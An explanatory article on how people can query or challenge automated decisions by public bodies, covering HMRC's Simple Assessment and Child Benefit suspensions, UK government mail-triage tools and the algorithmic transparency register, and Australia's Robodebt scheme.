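# How people can query or challenge automated decisions by public bodies

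## What it means to contest an automated decision

Public bodies in many countries use software to work out what people owe, what they may receive and whose case needs a closer look. Some of this software applies fixed rules, and some uses artificial intelligence (AI). People usually learn the result from an automated message, which is a letter, email, text or account notice that a system sends without anyone writing it. Contesting an automated decision means disputing a result that software produced or largely determined, and asking someone with authority to change it. Contestability is the degree to which affected people can do this and have a wrong decision corrected.

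An ordinary example is the Simple Assessment, a tax bill that HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the United Kingdom's tax authority, sends to people who owe income tax it cannot collect through their wages or pension. In a summer 2026 press release, HMRC put the number of these letters for the latest tax year at about 1.8 million. Its computers generate them when data from employers, banks and the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the State Pension, shows that tax is due.

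A Simple Assessment letter from HMRC lists three amounts: taxable income, tax already paid and tax owed. The recipient may want to know where the figures came from, whether they are right, whom to ask and by when, and whether the bill is still due in the meantime. The government's online guidance, *Check your Simple Assessment tax bill*, answers most of these questions. Recipients should compare the amounts with their own records. If any are wrong, they should call or write to HMRC within 60 days, stating which ones and what they should be. If HMRC agrees, it sends a new letter. If it disagrees, it sends a decision letter with its reasons, and the person then has 30 days to appeal. The bill is still due on the original date unless HMRC postpones it.

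### Outputs, decisions and ways to object

An output is whatever the software produces, such as a score, a match or a calculation, while a decision settles something for a person. In a Simple Assessment the two are almost the same, because the calculation is sent out as the bill. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, examines a case in which they were separate. The Home Office compared records of Child Benefit, a payment to families, with airline passenger data and gave HMRC a list of claimants who seemed to have left the country. The list was an output. HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 of the people on it between August and October 2025, and each suspension was a decision.

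HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff, not software, decided on the suspensions. But it had dropped a check from its earlier pilot, in which experienced staff looked at payroll records and removed people who were still working in Britain. Without that check, a misleading match could stop a family's money even when HMRC's own records suggested the match was wrong. Some claimants had booked a flight and cancelled it; others had flown out and come home by ferry. The decision to suspend harmed these claimants, but because the mistake was in the match, a useful reviewer had to check that too.

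People can object in several ways, and they ask for something different in each. The examples below show how each would look in the Child Benefit exercise.

| Way of objecting | What the person asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Query | An explanation or an informal check | A parent phones HMRC to ask why the payment stopped |
| Correction of data | A change to a record | A parent asks the Home Office to amend its record of a cancelled flight |
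| Complaint | An apology, better service or compensation | A parent objects to a 14-page letter with over 70 questions |
| Review | A fresh look by the body that made the decision | A parent sends new evidence and requests a "mandatory reconsideration" |
| Appeal | A ruling from a body that can replace the decision | A parent who loses the reconsideration goes to a tribunal |

A person can easily succeed in correcting a record or making a complaint and still not get the decision changed. If HMRC stopped a payment because of a flight record, amending the record does not restart the payment until HMRC acts on the change. A successful complaint may bring an apology but leave the decision in place.

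Sometimes a person must query a decision before appealing it. Under the staff instructions in HMRC's *PAYE Manual*, a person can query a Simple Assessment by phone but must appeal in writing, and the computer system blocks staff from recording an appeal if no query came first. An ordinary query does not pause collection of the tax, but staff can pause it by setting a "query and suspend" marker if the case needs more investigation. If nobody closes the query, the system closes it after six months and issues a revised calculation, even if the result has not changed. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group warns that anyone who does not query within 60 days loses the right to do so unless HMRC chooses to accept a late query. Appeals go to the First-tier Tribunal.

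Formal routes may account for only a small share of corrections. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee that HMRC had closed about 23,700 of the Child Benefit cases by late July 2026 and found some 14,400 of those claimants eligible. There had been only about 300 mandatory reconsiderations by the end of April. Nearly all the eligible families therefore got their money back through phone calls, documents or HMRC's own checks.

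### The steps of a challenge

A wrong decision gets corrected only if a whole series of things goes right:

1. The message arrives.
2. The person sees that it may be wrong.
3. The message names a route for questioning it.
4. The route reaches someone.
5. That person has the evidence and the power to change the result.
6. The correction takes effect, and the public body checks similar cases.

Errors can be hard to spot. On its Tax Confident website, HMRC describes the Simple Assessment as "usually very accurate" but still worth checking. Checking can catch a missing payslip or a wrong bank balance, but it works badly when the method of calculation is wrong, as it was for the State Pension. The consumer journalist Flanagan, in *Are you paying the right amount of tax on your state pension?*, explains that taxable pension income should be 51 weeks at the current rate plus one week at the previous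 year's rate. HMRC's systems used 52 weeks at the current rate. With a current weekly rate of £230.25 and a previous rate of £221.20, this overstated taxable income by £9.05. The wrong figure went into about 760,000 Simple Assessments for 2024–25 alone.

A pensioner could have checked carefully and still missed the error. The government's guidance recommends multiplying a four-weekly benefit payment by 13 to get the yearly total, which repeats the mistake of counting 52 weeks at the current rate. The error had been in Simple Assessments since 2016–17. According to GB News' *'HMRC need to fix this!' Pensioners warned over tax return error*, a tax expert first spotted it while looking over his own online return.

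People who know that something is wrong may still not challenge it. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users whose posts had been taken down by platforms. Of these, 245 had not appealed, and some said they did not know how or expected no reply. The survey covered private platforms, but the same reasons can also apply to decisions by public bodies. In the Child Benefit exercise, however, people did call. HMRC handled one call in the first week and 3,205 in the last week of October, by which time it needed a dedicated phone team.

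HMRC also gave front-line staff more power to settle cases. At first it asked claimants for return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary of their medical record. It already held payroll data that would have settled many cases, but judged the temporary staff doing the work too inexperienced to interpret it. From the end of October, staff could accept a claimant's confirmation by phone, without documents. This let them put mistakes right quickly, but the National Audit Office thinks it probably lowered the standard of evidence, so some of the people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible may not have been.

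HMRC also reviewed its other open cases. It trained the new staff to run a simpler payroll check on them, and by mid-November it had reinstated 5,327 payments automatically. It could not tell the National Audit Office how long reinstatement took on average.

An invented example shows how the losses add up. Suppose a public body makes 1,000 wrong decisions. Of the people affected, 80% read the message; 60% of those suspect an error; 50% of those get through to someone who can deal with it; and that person corrects 50% of the cases. The number of corrected decisions is

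1,000 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 120.

Suppose a public body makes 1,000 wrong decisions, and its review office receives justified challenges to 240 of them and upholds half. That leaves 880 decisions wrong, although the office's 50% success rate looks much better. Even if it upheld all 240 challenges, 760 wrong decisions would still stand because the people affected never reached the review office. Appeal statistics alone are therefore a poor guide to how many errors remain. Unlike the other improvements, checking similar cases after a successful challenge can correct decisions that nobody challenged. If one faulty rule caused all 1,000 errors, a single successful challenge could lead the body to correct them all, including those affecting people who never opened their decision letter.

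Real figures for such a chain are scarce. When an MP asked how many Simple Assessments were incorrect, the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025) replied in *Self-assessment* that HMRC holds no central data on how many it has amended or withdrawn.

### Where the idea came from

Administrative law, which governs how public authorities treat individuals, provides most of what a person needs to challenge a decision. In their paper on the Australian system, Lyons and colleagues list what it offers someone facing an adverse decision. It is good practice for the authority to warn the person beforehand and let them respond, which helps to secure a fair hearing. The authority then notifies the person of the decision and how to seek review. A person with the right to appeal can request a statement of reasons, which sets out the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the grounds for the decision.

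Australian law also gives different reviewers different powers to change a decision. In a merits review, the reviewer reconsiders the facts, the law and the policy and can make a new decision. In judicial review, a court considers only whether the authority acted lawfully, and if it did not, the court can send the case back for a new decision. If the authority's only mistake was getting a person's income wrong, that person generally needs a merits review.

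In the United States the equivalent protection is constitutional. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a 2024 article on government AI, traces it to the guarantee of due process, which entitles people to notice they can understand and a chance to object. Lyons and colleagues cite the schoolteachers of Houston, Texas, whose district used a statistical model to rate them and dismissed some of them based on its scores. The model's owner treated its method as a trade secret. The teachers argued successfully that they could not meaningfully challenge a dismissal when they could not find out how the model had calculated their scores.

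Contestability became a separate principle in Australia in 2019. *Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper from the national science agency CSIRO (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019), proposed eight voluntary principles for AI. The seventh called for "an efficient process to allow that person to challenge the use or output" of an algorithm that affects them. The current version, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles*, calls for a "timely" process instead of an efficient one. It covers communities, groups and the environment as well as individual people, but it applies only where an AI system has a significant impact.

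The discussion paper drew more than 130 written submissions. For *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) read the 116 that were public and analysed the 65 that dealt with challenges or remedies. Submitters agreed that contestability protects individuals, but disagreed about whether it is valuable in itself or only as a means to fairness and accountability. Most envisaged an appeal after the decision, like those that already exist for human decisions, starting with an internal review and then going to an ombudsman, tribunal or court. Many wanted a human reviewer. No submission described in any detail how a person would lodge a challenge.

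Lyons and colleagues doubt that the familiar procedures will always suit software. A human reviewer could check the input data, but the submissions mostly left open whether the reviewer should also examine how the algorithm works, or ignore its result and start afresh. The submissions came largely from universities and companies, so they are better evidence of what institutions expected than of what a person with a wrong bill would want.

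A second, more technical line of work uses the same word for tools that let expert users probe a model, see why it produced an output and feed corrections back. One such system evaluates the work of psychotherapists and lets them trace and dispute its assessments. *Designing for Contestation*, by Lyons and colleagues, calls this "designing for contestability" and distinguishes it from "designing for contestation", which means giving affected people the information and the process they need to appeal. A screen that showed HMRC's staff how weak a particular travel match was might have prevented a suspension, but it would not have helped a parent who had already lost the payment and needed a phone number. The European legal right to contest some automated decisions concerns appeals by affected people.

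### The case for contestability, and the main doubt

The most practical argument for contestability is that challenges correct errors in other people's cases as well as the challenger's. A group at Monash University warned in its submission that without contestability, a failing system can go undetected for long periods. According to Lawfare's article, one disputed case can also save public money by exposing a systemic fault that would otherwise be repeated.

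Another argument is respect, because a decision about someone's income or job affects how they can live, and letting them answer it treats them as a person with something to say, even if the result stands. There is also an argument from accountability, since a public body that must give reasons to an outsider has to be able to produce them. The Digital Transformation Agency's *9. Contestability*, guidance for Australian government bodies, adds that this improves the quality and consistency of decisions.

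These arguments support different requirements. If the aim is only to remove errors, a public body could recheck its decisions without hearing from anybody. To respect people, it has to listen to them, and to be accountable, it has to let somebody outside see what it did.

The main doubt about contestability is that it leaves the work of finding errors to the people they harm. These people must read the letter, suspect the figure, collect the papers and make the call, often after losing the money they live on. Before the Child Benefit exercise, HMRC assessed this as a "small" additional burden for eligible families, some of whom then received the form with more than 70 questions. In its submission on the Australian principle, the consultancy KPMG objected that the "onus of contest shouldn't rest solely with victims", and the Gradient Institute, a research body, pointed out that some people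 have far less time, money and knowledge for an appeal than others. Bias against a group is especially hard to see from a single letter. Lyons and colleagues also cite a warning from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, that governments have used their appeal procedures as a reason to resist oversight and reform.

This doubt is no reason to stop people appealing, but it is a strong reason not to rely on appeals to keep a system accurate. Lyons and colleagues therefore call contestability the last line of defence. The State Pension error supports this view. The average overpayment in 2024–25 was about £2, hardly worth a phone call, though together the overpayments came to about £2 million. The government had earlier told Parliament that affected people could call HMRC to have the figure amended (Parallel Parliament, *State Retirement Pensions*). HMRC later changed its approach,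 and Marks (2026) wrote to the Treasury Committee on 3 September that it would find the affected taxpayers itself, going back to 2020–21, and repay about 3.2 million people some £19.3 million without requiring a claim. Anyone who overpaid before 2020–21 still has to ask for repayment and supply the evidence.

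## Automatic replies and sorted inboxes in British government

People who want a public body to correct something, such as a tax bill or benefit decision, often have to write to it, and software may process the message before staff read it. The software may send an automatic reply, pass the message to a team or mark it as urgent. A mistake at this stage can delay the request, though it doesn't change the original bill or decision.

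The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has published a good deal about the tool that sorts its registration inbox. Organisations and sole traders that process personal information must pay the ICO a fee unless they are exempt, and they write to this inbox about registering, paying or updating their details. *Registration Inbox AI* (2022), the ICO's public record of the tool, reports that the inbox receives about 23,000 emails a month.

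### How the ICO's tool answers an email

The tool looks for one type of request, a change of business address. If it rates an email as at least 80% likely to contain one, it replies with a link to an online form. Everyone else gets an acknowledgement with an estimate of when the ICO will deal with their email. The tool cannot change an address itself. Before it went live in May 2021, staff read and answered every email and had a backlog of about 4,000, according to the ICO's *Machine Learning* (2021), an assessment of the risks to people's data.

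The tool uses a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that compares the words in a new message with the words in old ones. From a set of past emails, it learns how common each type of request is and how often each word appears in each type. For a new email, it then calculates a score for each type:

score = share of past emails of that type × frequency of the first word in that type × frequency of the second word in that type, and so on.

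Dividing each score by the total of all the scores turns it into a probability.

Suppose, for example, that half of all past emails asked for a change of address, and the word "moved" appeared in 30% of those and 10% of the rest. Based on that word alone, a new email containing "moved" scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for a change of address and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for anything else. The probability that it asks for a change of address is therefore 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.05), or 75%. This is below the threshold, so the sender gets the plain acknowledgement.

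The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words appear independently of one another within each type of email, which isn't true of real emails. Suppose the word "premises" appears in exactly the same emails as "moved". It adds no information, but the classifier counts it as new evidence. The scores become 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045 and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, and the probability rises to 90%. The sender now gets the link, although still only 75% of the people who write these two words want to change their address.

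The percentages can also become inaccurate when the mix of emails in the inbox changes. Suppose the words in an email are four times as likely to appear in an address request as in other emails. If half of all emails are address requests, the probability that this email is one is 80%, but if only a fifth are, it is 50%. The ICO built the tool partly to move these requests out of the inbox and onto its website. In Government Transformation Magazine's *The algorithmic tool freeing ICO's resources*, the ICO's digital director, Mike Fitzgerald, described a significant shift of enquiries to automated channels. If fewer people emailed about addresses as a result and nobody retrained the tool, its percentages for address requests would have become too high.

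A classifier is well calibrated when its percentages match reality. To check this, the ICO could take a batch of emails that scored about 80% and count how many of the senders wanted to change their address. It has not published such a count, or any other accuracy figure, in its record, although it reviews the tool monthly to see which requests the tool may be missing. Even with good calibration, the threshold would limit how many people get the link by mistake but would not measure how many wanted the link and scored too low to get it.

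### What happens after a wrong reply

If an email asking to change an address scores below 80%, the sender gets the acknowledgement and waits for staff. A payment query that scores above 80% gets a link to a form for changing an address, which the sender never mentioned. In its record, the ICO states that wrongly classified emails receive the acknowledgement, but this is true only of address requests that score too low. The ICO was more accurate in its earlier risk assessment, where it recognised that a false positive (an email wrongly classified as an address request) would trigger the link.

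The ICO explains in its privacy notice that the original email stays in the inbox either way, and staff deal with it as they would have before. Fitzgerald also told Government Transformation Magazine that the ICO contacts organisations that do not respond to the automatic reply or complete the form.

This is a solid safeguard, and it largely supports the ICO's answer in the appeals section of the record, which is that no appeal is needed "as no decision is being made". A wrong link does not change anybody's registration, so a tribunal would have nothing to overturn. But the ICO's answer depends on staff reading the original email, and it leaves out what the recipient of a wrong link needs to know. Recipients who aren't told that a person will still read their email may fill in the wrong form, or write again and add to the backlog. The ICO's risk assessment describes the link email as explaining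 the online service and the security PIN needed to use it, but does not mention instructions for what to do if the link is wrong.

In November 2023, someone used freedom of information law to ask how the ICO tells people that an algorithm has made or aided a decision about them. The ICO (2023) replied that it held no such information, because neither the inbox tool nor its website chatbot makes decisions, so nobody was subject to a solely automated decision. But the request also covered decisions that software had only aided. The ICO told the requester that they could challenge the reply by asking for a review within 40 working days, and then by complaining to the ICO in its role as regulator.

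It is unclear whether the inbox tool is still in use. In the 2023 reply, the ICO confirmed that it was using the tool, and in June 2025 its privacy notice still described machine learning tools that review emails and may trigger automatic replies. The ICO's *Changes to this privacy notice* lists an update to that page in October 2025.

### The public register and its appeals field

The ICO published its record during a pilot of the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), the template British public bodies use to publish facts about their algorithmic tools. The government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), applies it to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public and to those that interact with the public directly. Each record has a short first tier for general readers and a longer second tier for journalists, campaigners and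 other specialists. Once they have the facts, most teams need three to five hours to write a record.

The contact email is in the first tier. The guidance recommends a team address, which still works after someone leaves and reduces the risk of targeted phishing. The "appeals and review" field is in the second tier. A public body must complete it if the tool falls under Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which the guidance quotes as covering solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A body that considers an appeals process unnecessary can instead explain why in a short sentence.

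The guidance includes a sample of a good entry, about an invented council whose software allocates about 3,000 secondary school places a year. The software recommends a school for each child, and the admissions team checks the results and can override them. Parents then have two weeks to appeal, giving their reasons. Council officers handle the appeals, which are likely to succeed only if the council has misapplied its admissions criteria. The council uses the number of successful appeals as one measure of how well the software performs.

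This entry gives a parent the deadline, the grounds and an idea of who will decide, but the parent might still struggle to use it. The software estimates travel time to school with a company's proprietary model. The case officer gets an explanation of how each factor counted and a map for checking distances. The example does not mention sending the explanation or the map to parents, who would need them to show that the travel time was wrong.

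Real entries are much shorter. Besides the one for the registration inbox, four records cover tools that handle correspondence:

- The ICO's *ICE 360 Case Creation Automation* describes software that turns emailed complaints and enquiries into case files.
- The FCDO's *Correspondence Triage* covers a tool that sorts mail for the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), usually known as the Foreign Office.
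- The DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* covers a system that reads letters to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP).
- The DfE's *Correspondence Drafter* covers a tool that drafts replies for staff at the Department for Education (DfE).

The table compares what all five give as a contact and what they offer by way of appeal.

| Record | Contact given | "Appeals and review" entry |
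|---|---|---|
| ICO, registration inbox | Data protection officer and helpline | Not needed, because the tool makes no decision |
| ICO, case creation | Data protection officer | No mechanism, because the tool makes no decision about cases |
| FCDO, triage | The mailbox that the tool sorts | Not applicable; staff review all emails, and rights to challenge the response are unaffected |
| DWP, White Mail | None | Not applicable; the tool does not affect benefit awards |
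| DfE, drafting | Three named members of staff | The person can reply to the correspondence address with further questions |

None of the five records quotes an automated message that tells people how to query a result. The DfE's record comes closest, but staff check and send the replies that its tool drafts, so they are not strictly automated. The tool uses the department's briefing packs, and the DfE expects it to eventually handle about 800 of the roughly 1,000 queries the department receives each month. The route for querying a reply is also modest, because a person who writes back to dispute an answer could get another one drafted from the same briefing pack.

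The DfE lists individuals as contacts, which the guidance advises against. The Foreign Office gives the address of the mailbox that its tool sorts, so a complaint about the tool would go through the tool first.

All five tools handle mail, so their records are not a representative sample of the whole register. In January 2026 the register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, also listed software that assesses applications for advanced learner loans and checks claims for free prescriptions. Those tools come much closer to making decisions, and their entries may well include more information about appeals.

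### Why the register does not map appeal rights

The government once planned to do more. In its open government plan for 2021–2023, it acknowledged civil society groups' concern that people could not easily find out how to challenge a decision made with an algorithm's help, and that the routes for doing so did not always work. According to Open Government Partnership's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability (UK0100)*, the government promised to look into mapping the appeal mechanisms that administrative law, data protection law and other legislation already required, with a view to sharing the results with the public.

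Officials did the scoping work alongside a data protection bill and concluded that including the appeal mechanisms would be inappropriate while the ATRS was a pilot. The ATRS was still not ready when a new version of the bill reached Parliament in March 2023. The Open Government Partnership, an international body that tracks such promises, marked the commitment as complete with "no notable results".

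The pilot has since ended, and in February 2024 the government made the ATRS mandatory for central departments. The obligation is weak. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares the British register with China's, where companies must register a public AI service before they can lawfully launch it. British public bodies write their own records, nobody outside verifies them, and a body that publishes nothing faces no formal penalty. Under *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), some departments seeking approval for technology spending must explain how they comply, but saying that they do not comply does not automatically lead to refusal.

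Records can also go out of date without anyone correcting them. In 2022, Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published a record for a tool that grades the risk of domestic abuse, and promised an impact assessment before deployment. Pi and colleagues found that the police had put the tool on hold but had not updated the record by 2025. Pi and colleagues also cite a House of Lords report that called for regular checks and some form of penalty for missing or incomplete entries. Their study relies on published documents, so it shows that the system allows outdated records but not how common they are.

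The register has nonetheless grown from fewer than ten records in 2022 to over 70 by May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. In *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the Service promised to assess over the following year whether the records were achieving their purpose.

Few recipients of an automatic reply are likely to consult the register. Research described by the Open Government Partnership found that members of the public may not look for this kind of information but are glad that specialists can examine it for them. Specialists also struggle to examine automated decisions. In *AI and automation*, Leslie (2024), of the legal charity Public Law Project, reports on a December 2023 meeting of lawyers and campaigners. Many had worked with people who could not find out what part automation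 had played in a decision. Some said that authorities refused freedom of information requests by citing a law enforcement exemption without properly weighing it. When a client threatened to sue, the authority often fixed that client's problem before the case reached court, so the system itself went unexamined. Leslie wants a legal duty to comply with the ATRS.

### Language models at the Foreign Office and the ICO

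The Foreign Office's tool does far more than the ICO's inbox classifier. It handles every email sent to the department's main correspondence address, including letters from MPs and questions from the public. These emails have averaged 30,540 a month since March 2024. The tool extracts the sender's name and address, identifies the topic, summarises the message and enters the details in a case management system. It can also suggest a standard reply, such as one for a petition that many people have sent, or identify emails that another department should handle. Staff write, approve and send the replies.

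Some of these tasks use GPT-4.1, a large language model, which is a general-purpose AI system that reads and writes text. The FCDO reports an accuracy of about 0.6 for the model that decides whether to forward an email, suggest a standard reply or log it as a case, compared with about 0.34 for the old model. If 0.6 held for all incoming mail, the tool would make the wrong choice about 12,200 times a month. A separate model decides whether an email needs any response, and scored 0.9 in testing.

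That second figure matters most to someone with a complaint, but accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of mistake the model makes. If it gets 900 of 1,000 emails right, the 100 mistakes could all be emails wrongly put forward for a reply, which wastes staff time, or they could all be from people who needed an answer and were marked as needing none. The Foreign Office does not publish the split. It reports that the tool's general model for picking out contact details finds about 67% of those it should, and it lists saving incorrect names or email addresses as a key risk. A mistake of that kind could send a reply to the wrong place even if staff had answered the question correctly.

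The main safeguard is human review. The member of staff handling an email can overwrite the tool's labels, and staff review all emails after triage, according to the record's appeals entry. If they do this properly, a person whose message the tool has marked as needing no response should still get one. The department does not say how long reviewers spend on each message or how often they change a label. It says people keep their right to appeal the response they receive, but that right is of little use to people who receive no response.

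People who write about violence may need that check more than others. Microsoft, which supplies the software, filters out material it considers offensive or too sensitive, and its models then return nothing useful. The Foreign Office classes those emails as offensive so that staff can look at them. Someone describing torture or a violent attack on a relative abroad could plausibly trigger the same filter as someone sending abuse. Whether they get help would then depend on a member of staff opening a mislabelled email.

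The tool still appears to be in use. The department published the record in December 2025, and the register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, still listed it in 2026.

The ICO uses the same model on emails that are more likely to contain a challenge, including complaints about how organisations have handled people's data. Staff used to spend 12 to 15 minutes creating each case by hand. In its record, first published in January 2026, the ICO expects the software to create at least 90% of the roughly 6,340 cases opened each month. The software attaches the original email to the file, and a case officer must check the details and give feedback on how well it did. If the software cannot complete a case, it passes the email to staff.

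These are better safeguards than an appeal against a wrongly filled box would be. The evidence that the software works is much weaker. Under "model performance", the ICO lists the model's results on standard benchmarks, including 46% on a test of advanced mathematics. It gives no figure for how often the model extracts the right name, organisation or complaint from an email. The ICO identifies the risk that the software links a case to the wrong contact and staff then write to the wrong person.

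### White Mail at the Department for Work and Pensions

DWP staff call a letter "white mail" if it is not on one of the department's own forms. A handwritten letter disputing a benefit decision would normally be white mail, as would a note about a new address or a plea for urgent help. The department scans about 25,000 of these documents a day. Software converts the writing into text, redacts personal details and searches for signs that the writer may be vulnerable, such as references to suicide, domestic abuse or financial hardship. An analytics team checks a daily list of the people the software flags and passes their cases to staff who can help. A companion tool labels each letter with one of nine themes, such as a change of bank account, so that it reaches the right benefit team.

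Both tools use a language model called BART. It turns each theme into a statement, such as "this letter is about a change of address", and estimates how strongly the letter supports it. This is called zero-shot classification because the model can sort letters into themes without first training on examples of each.

The DWP's testing was limited for a system that looks for people at risk of suicide. Before deployment, the department tried the scanner on at least 15 invented letters per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters, and it reports no failures. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because a scanner that misses one letter in ten has about a 21% chance of getting 15 out of 15 right (0.9^15). After launch, staff reviewed the results daily and adjusted the thresholds, which the DWP says improved precision, the share of flagged letters that deserved a flag.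 Raising a threshold often improves precision by flagging fewer letters, so it can cause the scanner to miss more people. The DWP has published no figures on how many letters the scanner wrongly flags or misses.

The department says it redacts information about protected characteristics before the analysis. But the scanner is meant in part to find signs of poor mental health, which can amount to a disability, a protected characteristic in British equality law. If the redaction removed all such information, the scanner could not find those signs.

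The DWP responds to worries about missed letters by saying that the scanner replaces none of its ordinary casework. Staff must still assess every letter on its merits, and a flag cannot raise or lower a benefit. On this account, someone whose letter the scanner misses is no worse off than before it existed. That is a good answer as long as staff give unflagged letters as much attention as they used to. But it does not justify the DWP's statement elsewhere in the record that it identified no key risk at any stage, because missing a suicidal person's letter is an obvious risk.

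The DWP also withheld a list of the AI tools it planned to put on the register when someone requested it, citing a freedom of information exemption for material that a public body intends to publish later. The ICO rejected that argument in *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025), a ruling dated 24 September, and ordered the DWP to release the list within 30 days, apart from entries it had already published. The White Mail record appeared on 27 November, but it gives no website or contact email, so a claimant who finds it still does not know whom to ask about it.

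In that record, the DWP describes both tools as in live service, and they were still on the register in January 2026. Universal Credit claimants also write to the department's staff through an online journal. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reports that the department uses an algorithm to screen about two million journal messages a month for words suggesting a risk of harm.

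### Whether sorting a message is a decision

The ICO, the Foreign Office and the DWP all justify the lack of an appeal by saying that their software handles messages and does not decide cases. Under data protection law, they are probably right most of the time, because a label on an email rarely has the legal or similarly significant effect that triggers special safeguards. In practice, whether the lack of an appeal matters depends on what happens to a message with the wrong label.

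Imagine that two people send identical letters disputing a benefit overpayment, and the software labels one correctly and the other as a change of address. The wrong label has no effect if staff read both letters within a few days and treat them alike. But if the second letter spends six weeks in the wrong queue, or nobody answers it, the label has affected how the department treats that person's challenge, at least for the time being.

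Deadlines make this worse. Someone who queried a Simple Assessment on day 50 of the 60 allowed, and got an automatic reply about something else, might not realise until after the deadline that nobody had dealt with the query. They could probably show that they had written in time, but they would have to argue about the deadline as well as the tax.

The government's guidance on the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* treats the use of a tool as more important than the technology. Its example is software that converts images into text. A department that uses this software to archive old documents probably need not publish a record, but one that uses it to read paper application forms may have to, because poor performance on some people's handwriting could affect their chances. The same reasoning applies to mail. A tool that counts how many letters mention a change of address affects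 nobody in particular, but one that decides which letters staff read first, or which need no reply, can affect the people who wrote them.

The ICO's two tools do fairly well by this test because its staff still work from the original email. White Mail is harder to judge. Moving a suicidal person's letter to the front is clearly right, but when staff time is limited, other letters wait longer, and the DWP does not report how much longer. The Foreign Office's "no response required" label comes closest to a decision. If staff accept it without reading the email, the label in effect determines that the sender gets no reply.

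A formal appeal would be a clumsy remedy for these problems. A person whose email has gone astray wants somebody to read it, so they need to know that software may have sorted it and how to reach a member of staff. The ICO's *Make an enquiry* page covers the first point by telling people that large language models create the case and that a member of staff reviews and answers every enquiry. The ICO could put the same information in its automatic replies, where people would see it when they needed it.

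## Australia's Robodebt letters

Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to find and recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The Department of Human Services ran it through Centrelink, its benefits programme, and at first called it the Online Compliance Intervention. In a 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Prime Minister of Australia put the number of victims at more than 500,000.

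People usually learned they were in the scheme from an automatic letter, which for months did not include the phone number of the team that could explain it. Glenn (2017) examined the letters in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

### From a tax record to a debt

In its automated form, which began in July 2016, the scheme worked like this:

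1. The department sent the Australian Taxation Office details of people who had received benefits, and got back what employers had reported paying them.
2. Software compared each person's total earnings with what they had told Centrelink and picked out the discrepancies.
3. The system sent a letter to the person's account on myGov, the government's online portal, or to their last known address. They had 21 days to go online and confirm their income.
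4. In the online form, the person could accept the tax office's figure or enter what they had earned in each fortnight.
5. If they did not reply, accepted the figure or left gaps, the software spread the missing income evenly over the period they had worked for that employer.
6. The software recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and sent a debt notice for the difference, often with a 10% recovery fee.

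When a person did not reply, no official had to look at the case before the debt notice went out.

The fifth step, known as income averaging, was the scheme's central flaw. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only an annual total. For example, someone might earn 1,000 dollars a fortnight for the first half of a year, lose the job, and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Their tax record would show 13,000 dollars. If the employer gave the whole year as the period of employment, the software would divide this by 26 and assign 500 dollars to every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing.

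Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 dollars a fortnight. (The real rules were more complicated.) The false overpayment is then

(500 − 100) × 0.5 × 13 = 2,600 dollars,

or 2,860 dollars with the recovery fee. The person owes nothing.

Averaging could also make a debt too small. Someone who had the same job but claimed benefits all year and hid the income would owe (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 × 13 = 5,850 dollars. With averaged income, the software would calculate a debt of (500 − 100) × 0.5 × 26 = 5,200 dollars. In this example, averaging overcharges the honest claimant by 2,600 dollars and undercharges the dishonest one by 650.

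The department knew that averaging was risky. Its guidelines allowed it only after staff had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual income, and warned that it could give the wrong result for anyone who had worked for part of a year. Under the old manual process, a compliance officer asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. This took so much staff time that the department investigated only about 20,000 of some 300,000 discrepancies a year. Under the new scheme, it stopped asking employers and planned about 783,000 checks for 2016–17, 39 times as many as before.

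### What the letters said

The department changed its first letter on 20 January 2017 and again in February, after press criticism and meetings with the Ombudsman's office. The table compares the original version with the February one, using Glenn's description of both.

| | Before 20 January 2017 | From February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What the person should do | "Confirm" the income information | "Confirm or update" it |
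| Compliance helpline | Not in the letter | On the second page, in ordinary type |
| Asking for more time | Not mentioned | Still not mentioned, but explained in the online form |
| Time to reply | 21 days from the date of the letter | 28 days from the day it arrived |
| Effect of averaging | No clear explanation | Still no clear explanation |
| Getting into the online form | Through a myGov account | With a code printed in the letter |
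| Delivery | myGov or last known address | Registered post |

The original letter also did not mention that a compliance officer could help. The February letter said that it was not a debt notice and that people might need payslips or bank statements.

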